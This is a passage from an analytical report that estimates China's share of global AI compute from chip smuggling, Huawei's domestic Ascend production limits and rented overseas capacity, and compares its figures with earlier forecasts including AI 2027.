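The resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines it with the diversion estimate by drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e.

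Averaging also raises the low end. The low ends of the two estimates are 180,000 and 230,000, but the low end of their average is 290,000, because two independent draws are rarely both very low. The two estimates share some evidence, so their errors are probably related. Three large brokers appear in both lists, and the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers in its reporting on resale. A low end of about 200,000 is therefore safer.

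This also weakens Epoch AI's claim that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That figure is roughly the sum of the uncorrected allegations, and the diversion model, which corrects them, gives a meaningful chance that the total is lower.

Epoch AI's yearly medians are higher than the earlier ones, though all the ranges overlap:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
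| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its starting point for 2025, and Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from it, so the three estimates aren't independent. They differ in both the number and the kind of chips. Epoch AI thinks 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s and the rest were older A100s, whereas CNAS assumed 67 percent were H100s or H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were B200s or the similar B300s, so its average smuggled chip that year is worth 1.7 H100e.

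Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much higher figure than any of these. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, they say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At Dean's 2025 average of 0.75 kilowatts per H100e, that would be 2 million H100e. If most of the chips were H100s, which need perhaps 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and networking, it would be nearer 1.1 million. The article dates from December 2026, so the figure may include nearly a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's doesn't. Until outsiders can check the data, the claim makes the upper half of Epoch AI's range only slightly more plausible.

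### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Trade statistics can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on journalists or prosecutors. When goods move between two countries, both customs agencies record them, so the totals should roughly agree. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compared the two sets of records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

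Smuggling would produce this pattern, because an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to disguise the servers, while an importer in China has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. In October 2026, Malaysian officials seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that shippers had declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

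Hardware in Epoch AI's list of cases costs about $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e, so the missing $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median. That fits the median well for a single transit country. A total near the bottom of the range would be hard to reconcile with this figure unless Malaysia handled most of the trade.

But the gap is only an indirect measure of smuggling. Some of the servers may be ordinary machines without AI chips. Customs agencies also usually record imports by country of origin, so if Malaysia exports a server to Hong Kong and a dealer there sells it to the mainland, China's statistics can list it as Malaysian while Malaysia's don't list it as an export to China. The gap also misses anything that enters China under a false label or through other countries. Analysts can't simply add the gap to the criminal cases either,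 because they might count the same hardware twice. Megaspeed's missing hardware, which Epoch AI values at about $1.7 billion, was supposed to be in Malaysia, so it could account for half of the gap.

Import surges alone are much weaker evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Companies were building data centers in Malaysia at the time and rushing to beat a planned American rule, so either legitimate construction or smuggling could explain the surge.

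Individual shipping records are more specific but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They confirm the routes and some of the buyers but are almost no help in estimating the volume.

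### Why smuggling raises China's share but not the world's total

Nvidia's recorded sales already include smuggled chips, so smuggling only moves them from another owner's count to China's.

Using the 1.33 million H100e that Chinese companies had from legal purchases and domestic makers at the end of 2025, and a world total of 20.2 million, China's owned share would be:

| Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) | China's total | China's share | Smuggled part of China's total |
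|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33M | 6.6% | 0% |
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 1.62M | 8.0% | 18% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 1.78M | 8.8% | 25% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 1.99M | 9.9% | 33% |
| 1,600,000 (Epoch AI, high) | 2.93M | 14.5% | 55% |

The median estimate of smuggled chips brings China's share of the world's compute to almost exactly a tenth, excluding rented chips. Each additional 200,000 smuggled H100e adds a percentage point to that share, so the range of estimates is wide enough to support either view.

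Unlike smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies make add to both China's total and the world's. Huawei also obtained processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of US rules. These dies belong in the count of Huawei's chips, so including them in the smuggling estimate too would count them twice.

Analysts can make the same mistake with transit countries. If they count a server in Malaysia's total because Malaysia imported it, and count it again in an estimate of chips smuggled into China, they have to subtract it from Malaysia's total. Dean's rule for the "rest of the world" avoids this double counting, but it covers smuggled and rented chips together, so his forecast doesn't show how many of each he expected.

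### AI 2027's 450,000

AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 that China would smuggle in 450,000 H100e in the year to mid-2026 (footnote 35). Epoch AI's median estimate for calendar 2025 is 480,000, with a range of 189,000 to 1.3 million. The two figures are close, even though most of the evidence did not exist at the time of the forecast.

The details are less accurate. AI 2027's 60,000 GB300 superchips contain 120,000 AI processors, which would supply only 300,000 H100e at their 8-bit rating. The smuggling cases Epoch AI lists involved H100s, B200s and some A100s, and Epoch AI estimates 280,000 smuggled chips for 2025, more than twice as many processors as in AI 2027. So the scenario has too few chips and too high a rating for each, and the two errors largely cancel.

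The periods also overlap by only six months, and none of these estimates covers the first half of 2026. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, AI 2027's estimate of the flow was correct. If it fell by a third, the flow was 320,000, and China's share of the world stock in mid-2026 was about half a percentage point lower than the scenario's figure implies.

### Has enforcement reduced the flow?

Seizures have been tiny compared with the estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysian officials link one network to seizures worth just over $25 million in at least five cases. That is less than 1 percent of the two-year trade gap. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case* reports that prosecutors in Taiwan accuse a network of smuggling 74 servers to China before the coast guard seized another 56 in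 May 2026. At the usual eight chips per server, the 56 seized servers would have held about 450 chips.

Cutting off a large buyer could reduce smuggling much more. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Supermicro indictment broke up what prosecutors describe as a growing operation. Epoch AI thinks disruptions like these may have reduced the number of chips smuggled, but gives no estimate for 2026.

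The most important new rule came in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US and the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The rule covers the main Southeast Asian smuggling routes but not India, which is on one of the routes C4ADS found. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it, since critics accuse Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling an earlier crackdown. The rule came too late to affect the number of chips smuggled in most of 2026.

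More enforcement could also make the estimates rise while smuggling falls. Each new case adds to the list of allegations, and if the assumed detection rate stays at 25 percent, every newly discovered chip adds four to the estimate. Epoch AI would have to raise the rate as investigators became more active, but it has no direct way of knowing by how much.

### What would narrow the range

The Megaspeed investigation would help most in the short run. The rough calculation above would rise by about 180,000 H100e if prosecutors established that all 50,000 missing processors went to China, and fall by the same amount if they established that none did. Nvidia probably has some of the relevant records. US prosecutors have subpoenaed it as a witness in both the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. The Supermicro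 case could also show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China beyond the $510 million that prosecutors have traced.

A systematic audit would be better still, because it would replace the borrowed detection rate with a measured one. Auditors could pick a random sample of large buyers in Southeast Asia and compare the chips Nvidia sold them with the chips in their data centers, as Nvidia's catalogue did for Megaspeed. They would have to check the hardware itself because, according to Allen, smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

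Analysts could also extend the Malaysian comparison to Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam, Taiwan and Hong Kong, preferably using the number of servers as well as their value. If the gaps for all the transit countries added up to about $4 billion, a total above a million H100e would be hard to defend. A combined gap of $12 billion would fit Epoch AI's median. The best counts of Chinese dealers are from 2024, so a new survey would also help, particularly if it asked whether dealers sell to users or to each other.

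## How many AI chips China can make

In AI 2027, Huawei supplies more than half of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026, so the scenario's estimate depends heavily on what Chinese factories can produce.

Making an Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, takes several steps. A chip factory prints processor dies on round silicon wafers, and only some of the dies work. The fraction that do is the yield. A memory maker stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then joins two processor dies and eight HBM stacks into one chip, and some of these assemblies fail too. Output is therefore

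Finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

If Huawei has enough dies for 1 million chips but enough memory for only 300,000, it can make at most 300,000, and producing more wafers would not raise that limit. So one analyst can say China could make millions of AI chips while another expects a few hundred thousand, and both can be right.

### Wafers and yield

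SMIC makes most of China's advanced dies. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) conservatively estimate that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They think 20,000 wafers a month would be plenty for Huawei's Ascend chips.

A rough calculation supports these estimates. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimeters, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. At 20,000 wafers a month, that comes to about 19 million dies a year. Even if only 18 percent of them worked, Huawei would have 3.5 million dies, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs at two dies each.

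The 18 percent yield comes from an example in Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip roadmap. Defects are spread fairly evenly over a wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain one. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter phone processors work, the yield for a die of *A* square millimeters is about 0.7^(*A*/137). That gives 18 percent at 665 square millimeters and 35 percent at 400.

This also explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is weaker than the 910C. Its two dies measure about 400 square millimeters each, so a wafer provides about 3.3 times as many working dies as it does for the 910C. Each 950 has only about half the computing power of an H100, versus about three quarters for the 910C, but Huawei still gets more than twice as much compute from each wafer.

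Some claims about SMIC are too optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei would get more than 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave it half of its advanced capacity, even with a yield below 50 percent. At 60,000 wafers a month, half of that capacity is 90,000 wafers a quarter, or about 7 million dies, so about 70 percent of them would have to work to reach 5 million.

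SMIC's starting capacity is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to increase its advanced capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month. This implies a starting capacity of about 20,000, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025.

### The dies from Taiwan

So far, Huawei has been able to supplement SMIC's output with dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that it illicitly obtained more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. TSMC says it followed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

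These dies could account for nearly every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. These chips needed about 2 million dies in total, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the assemblies failed.

SMIC made Ascend dies in this period. SemiAnalysis expected it to make enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, but the shipments don't show that it did. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

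SemiAnalysis expected the Taiwanese dies to run out by about mid-2026. The first real test of whether SMIC can supply Huawei at scale therefore comes in the second half of 2026, after the period that AI 2027's footnote covers.

### From memory stacks to finished chips

HBM is the scarcer component. Washington announced controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes and a 910C has 128, so each chip needs eight:

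7,000,000 ÷ 8 = 875,000 sets of memory

875,000 × 70% = about 610,000 finished chips

The 70 percent packaging yield is an assumption. At the 80 percent that Epoch AI uses, the same stacks would make 700,000 chips.

China obtained about 13 million stacks in total before the controls took effect. SemiAnalysis says that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is simply 13 million divided by eight and allows for no packaging failures. Epoch AI's more careful calculation shows what Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

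| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile | 13.0M |
| Huawei's part, assumed to be 80% | 10.4M |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | −1.5M |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | −6.1M |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8M |

The remaining stacks would make another 280,000 910Cs. Both subtractions allow for a fifth of the packages failing.

After that, Huawei needs Chinese or smuggled memory. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 chips before packaging losses, or 175,000 if 70 percent of the packages work. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 chips again does not allow for packaging losses.

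CXMT already makes a lot of ordinary memory, but it hasn't fixed the HBM shortage by converting factories, for reasons Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) explain in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They estimate that only 35 percent of its HBM dies work and that stacking succeeds 70 percent of the time, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. Ordinary memory also provides more than three times as many bits per wafer and is more profitable at 2026 prices. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

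SemiAnalysis still expects CXMT to expand HBM production because it assumes Beijing will push the company to do so. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

### What Huawei is making in 2026

The published figures for 2026 are targets, orders and estimates, not counts of chips shipped. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, the same number that Huawei expects to ship according to the Wall Street Journal. Multiplying Epoch AI's chip counts by their 8-bit ratings (16-bit for the 910C) shows how much each source of memory contributes:

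| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, against 23 million for Nvidia. At the top of its uncertainty range, Huawei reaches 6 percent.

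The 430,000 910Cs exceed the 280,000 in the stockpile calculation because Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save some of its stockpile for 2026. Epoch AI infers the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. SemiAnalysis, which first reported the scheme, thought in September 2025 that these two distributors had stopped, though it did not think HBM smuggling had ended.

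SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026 was therefore close for chips that use Chinese HBM. It was far too low for Huawei's total because the stockpile lasted longer than expected and because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that uses slower memory instead of HBM. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. The 950PR is built for the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's input, which requires a lot of arithmetic and less memory traffic.

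Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* attributes the $12 billion figure to the Financial Times and says it is based on existing orders for the 950PR. If Huawei sold 805,000 chips in 2025, it earned about $9,300 per chip, and at that price $12 billion would mean sales of about 1.3 million chips. That is a little below Epoch AI's estimate, but new orders could close the gap.

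Another reason for caution is that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, JP Morgan estimates, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in June 2026 would become a chip in early 2027. Nearly all of Huawei's 2026 output therefore comes from wafers already in production by the middle of the year, and a sudden increase in SMIC's capacity after that would come too late to add much to that year's total.

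### The competing forecasts

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely even for 2025. In the middle of that year, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave reporters a figure of 300,000 to 400,000. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, a blog post citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, and SemiAnalysis's figure is more than twice as high.

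The longer forecasts compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's:

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 chips | 1M | 2M |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 800,000 (5% of Nvidia's compute) | 2M (4%) | 4M (2%) |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5M (under 4%) | |

The Council on Foreign Relations' often-quoted figures of 5, 4 and 2 percent for Huawei's compute production relative to Nvidia's come from its aggressive case. In its median case, Huawei produces less than 3 percent as much compute as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027. The aggressive case has Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025. The Council described that as double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. The Council cites SemiAnalysis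 for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but it appears to have confused 2025 with SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. The aggressive case was therefore about right for 2025.

The aggressive case may understate China's share for 2027. Four million Ascend 950s provide about as much compute as 2 million H100s, so a 2 percent share implies that Nvidia makes around 100 million H100e that year. Epoch AI doesn't expect Nvidia to come close to that until 2028. If Nvidia makes 50 million H100e in 2027, Huawei's share is 4 percent. The median case has the same problem, and its corrected share would be about 2 percent.

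Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. It assumes Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers claim more of it. The estimate leaves out slower memory, so it understates what Huawei could make without any foreign parts. The 750,000 950PRs planned for 2026 would provide three times as much compute as the chips with Chinese HBM.

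It also assumes that memory remains the tightest limit. Epoch AI notes that if packaging or processor dies run short first, its figures become upper bounds. Packaging is a risk because the Ascend 970, due in 2028, is supposed to be four times as powerful as the 950, while SMIC's next process offers only about 20 percent more transistors per unit of area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from bigger dies or more dies in each package, and both lower the yield.

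### Chinese makers other than Huawei

ChinaTalk estimates how many chips the other Chinese designers have sold:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
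| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

Together they have sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but those chips provide less than a third as much compute as Huawei's. Some of the counts stop in mid-2025, so the current totals are higher.

These companies compete with Huawei for the same wafers and HBM. When memory is the limit, an HBM stack that goes to Cambricon can't go into an Ascend, so adding an independent forecast for each company could count the same memory twice. In that case, their growth raises China's total only if they use memory that Huawei doesn't, or get more compute out of each stack.

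### AI 2027's two million Ascends

A footnote in AI 2027 has Huawei supplying 2 million 910Cs, worth 800,000 H100e, in the year to mid-2026. Even without packaging losses, that many chips would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than China's entire stockpile. They would also need 4 million processor dies, and TSMC had supplied 2.9 million. If the 2 million figure refers to dies, as the low rating of 0.4 H100e each suggests, Huawei would be making 1 million chips and would need 8 million stacks. Its share of the stockpile would have covered that, but it had already used most of that share, so it would still need other memory.

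By a rough estimate, Huawei made 1.15 million chips from mid-2025 to mid-2026, worth about 720,000 H100e. This adds half of SemiAnalysis's 2025 count, worth about 555,000 H100e, to half of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 880,000 H100e. The true figure is probably lower because Tom's Hardware expects full-scale 950PR shipments only in the second half of 2026, so Huawei may ship more then than in the first half.

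The footnote's forecast of 800,000 H100e was therefore good, even though its number of chips was far too high. Using 720,000 instead lowers China's share of the world stock in mid-2026 by only 0.3 percentage points, and counting the Chinese makers the footnote leaves out would make up much of that difference.

Dean's three-year lag for Chinese chips was also close, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years through 2030.

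### The dispute over CloudMatrix 384

Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384 on April 10, 2025, a week after AI 2027 came out. The system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's comparable system connected 72 chips. Large reasoning models need such close connections because their parameters don't fit on a few chips, so the chips must constantly exchange data.

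Huawei's CloudMatrix system prompted an online complaint that Dean's supplement leaves Chinese chipmakers out of its production model. Someone answered that the scenario predated the CloudMatrix announcement. The critic replied that Huawei's Ascend chips had been around for years and that developers had used them to train language models as early as 2022. Another participant thought CloudMatrix was in principle good enough for systems that rival Nvidia's over the next one to three years, ignoring cost and assuming everything worked. He pointed out, however, that Huawei had imported all of the dies and memory, so the system showed that China could design and assemble such machines but not that it could make the parts.

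The forecasters' side replied that Chinese production is covered elsewhere in the supplement and that the new system didn't change the conclusion. But Dean says there only that SMIC will ramp up and stay years behind, so readers can't tell what developments at SMIC or CXMT would make the forecast fail. The forecasters were still right about the outcome, since output estimates for the following year came close to their assumptions.

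CloudMatrix matters more for how well China can use its chips than for how many it has, because connecting chips doesn't add to the country's total compute. At 0.77 H100e per chip, a CloudMatrix system provides about 296 H100e, compared with 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip system with B200-class chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the CloudMatrix system draws nearly four times as much power, so it uses about 2.4 times as much electricity per unit of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even in its aggressive case, there would be enough 910Cs for fewer than 5,000 systems by 2027.

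It is less clear how much of the rated compute Chinese developers can use. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026 with software optimized for Ascends, and Chinese cloud companies offered it within hours. The V4 release is good evidence that Ascends can run leading Chinese models, but weak evidence that they can train them.

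Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system. In Huawei's CloudMatrix system, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, but Epoch AI expects data to move more slowly between distant chips in the larger system. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much more slowly.

### When a faster ramp could change the share

Chinese chip production alone can't keep China's share of global AI compute at a tenth in 2026. If the output of other Chinese chipmakers keeps its 2025 ratio to Huawei's, Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100e this year, roughly 4 percent of the 29 million the world would add at recent growth rates.

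AI 2027's forecast for the next year is harder to meet with Chinese-made chips. In its footnotes, China adds 5.3 million H100e between mid-2026 and August 2027. Huawei would make about 1.4 million of these by the end of August if it made 500,000 in the second half of 2026, then reached Epoch AI's 2028 rate for Chinese HBM a year early and kept making 950PRs with slower memory. Other Chinese makers would bring the total to 1.8 million. Smuggling and legal imports would have to provide the other two thirds.

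More memory could raise China's output much sooner than new wafer capacity could. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for all the advanced dies China could produce. They would add 3.9 million H100e, about 12 percent of the world's new compute. This is an upper limit, since SMIC would have to stop making almost everything else on its advanced lines. The potential gain explains why Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to loosen the HBM controls and, according to SemiAnalysis, didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

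Smuggled memory is less likely to have that effect. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would rise to 11 million H100e, about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But the memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls the amount implausibly large.

By 2028 more memory also helps less, because Huawei's chips fall further behind. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's output from Chinese HBM into two factors:

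| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73x | 11x |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7x | 9x |
| Overall advantage | about 200x | about 100x |

Nvidia's better chips therefore offset most of the improvement in China's memory supply. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, with its output from Chinese HBM rising from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

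China's domestic production could support a share of global AI compute near a tenth by around 2030 at the earliest. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario, China's memory makers increase the wafers they use for HBM 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 11 to 15 percent of Huawei and Nvidia's combined output if Nvidia stayed at its 2028 level, or 6 to 8 percent if Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030.

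After 2030, the outlook depends on technology that Huawei and its suppliers haven't yet shown they can mass-produce. Huawei plans to stack processor dies to make up for SMIC's older process, but its first Ascend with this design is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent. China may also develop its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which would remove the main limit on SMIC. In the CloudMatrix discussion, the forecasters' side gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the US in compute after 2030, partly for this reason and partly because it expected American companies to run short of electricity first.

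## How much computing Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese company that can't get enough chips at home can rent them in another country, which raises the share of global AI compute that China uses but not the share it owns. ByteDance, for example, rents chips from Oracle in Malaysia.

US export law encouraged such deals. The licensing rules have covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Renting needed no license in practice, so a Chinese company that wanted to use Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia had to rent them from a foreign company.

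### The rules before and after November 2026

BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Its October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule left unclear whether this covered chips in a third country whose owner rents them to such an entity. The Remote Access Security Act, the cloud bill that the House passed in January 2026, was still a proposal in mid-November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026).

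BIS then acted without it. Its new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, reports Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license when a data center gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

The limit applies to a single data center or to several that share workloads. It also covers chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. This exemption could matter a lot for ByteDance, since the same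 chips can run a recommender system or a language model.

The legal basis is shaky. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS now says the 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along, yet it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The rule is also written for exports and foreign data centers, so it may not cover chips that never left the US. ByteDance has rented those too, according to a report by The Information that TweakTown's *Loophole* summarizes.

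### The ceiling of 9 million

Cassia King published the widest estimate of Chinese renting in May 2026, six months before the new rule. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, she puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure comes from removing chips that Chinese firms couldn't be renting:

| Step | Removed (H100e) | Left (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide, 2022 to 2025 | | 20M |
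| Owners that don't sell cloud services, and sales to China | 4M | 16M |
| Capacity that cloud companies set aside for leading US AI labs | 5M | 11M |
| Part of Epoch AI's "Other" category | 2M | 9M |

The 5 million for the labs looks about right. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic total 4.5 million at the end of 2025, and King also includes data centers that opened as late as May 2026. The "Other" category in Epoch AI's data includes government-backed projects as well as small cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda, so the 2 million presumably belongs to buyers that don't rent out their chips.

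The remaining compute is all that Chinese firms could conceivably rent, which is far more than they do rent. American banks, European startups and Indian software companies rent from the same pool, which also includes chips that cloud companies use themselves. For example, Google owns about 5 million H100e and DeepMind uses about 1.6 million. A good part of the other 3.4 million must run search, advertising and YouTube.

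Cost is another reason to doubt that Chinese firms rent anywhere near the upper bound of 9 million H100e. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, the upper bound would cost $288 billion, which would be hard to miss in the accounts of the listed cloud companies, while the lower bound would cost about $21 billion. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000 H100e, if press reports are accurate.

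### Clusters that reporters have found

The lower bound rests on rentals that journalists have confirmed. Several of these deals have published chip counts, which convert to H100e at 2.5 per Blackwell chip (Nvidia's B200 generation):

| Customer | Where | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, from Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 90,000 |
| Tencent, from a Japanese provider | Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 |
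| ByteDance | Indonesia | 7,000 (under consideration) | 17,500 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 |
| Total | | 60,300 | 150,750 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports the Tencent deal, and Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post, reports the INF Tech one. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes both ByteDance projects, citing the Wall Street Journal. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, but it operated only about $100 million of hardware when it planned the $2.5 billion Blackwell cluster. It wasn't clear who would pay for the cluster. Nvidia said it had no objection to the deal.

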